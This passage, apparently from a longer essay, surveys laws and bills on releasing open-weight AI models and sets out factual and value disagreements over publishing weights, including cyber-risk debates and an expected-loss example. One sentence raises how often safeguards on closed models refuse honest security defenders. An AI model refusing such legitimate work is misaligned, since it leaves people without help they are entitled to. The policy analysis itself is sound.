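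The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites that host models to let people report illegal content and to deal with the reports. That helps when a model or its output is illegal, but a model that merely answers every question usually isn't illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release such a model. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the law lets the developer decide whether to release them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and an Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

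These thresholds leave out some important open models. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the Californian one. A state may also struggle to fine a foreign developer that publishes its weights online but does no business in that state.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government could also block a closed model after release, but blocking an open model achieves little once its weights are public, so prior approval may be the only check that works for open models.

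The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If a stranger had retrained an open model, a court would first have to decide whose model it was. None of the three proposals is law, and none would bind a developer who publishes from a country that ignores it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many disputes over open weights are factual, and better evidence could settle them. One is whether published models make attacks somewhat more frequent or cause a sudden jump in harm. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, pointed to the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3 and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights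 had been public from the start.

Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, returned to the question. Lambert largely kept to the earlier view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and disruptive repairs. The disclosures fit both views, because flaws come to light both when defenders find them and when attackers use them. Better evidence would compare the number of successful attacks traced to open models with the number of flaws defenders repaired using the same models.

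Two other factual disputes are easier to study. One is how quickly owners install repairs, which determines how useful a delay of four or seven months is. The other is how often safeguards on closed models block honest defenders. Hugging Face has described one case, and the companies that run those models could publish how many requests from security teams they refuse.

People who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether to publish. Suppose they accept that releasing a certain model would bring benefits worth $2 billion and a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so someone who compares only the averages would publish. Someone who triples the weight of a disaster, because it can't be undone or because the victims never agreed to the risk, would count the loss as $3 billion and hold the model back. A third person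 might give disasters no extra weight but put the chance at 0.3%. They would also hold the model back, but evidence could change their estimate.

People also differ over who should decide what a model may do. Some would rather trust a company that can watch for misuse and answer to a government. Others think that power is itself dangerous, especially if a handful of companies hold it, and would accept more crime to avoid it. When evidence is missing, those who worry most about irreversible harm want developers to show that a release is safe before they publish, while those who worry most about concentrated power want anyone who would restrict the release to show that it is dangerous.
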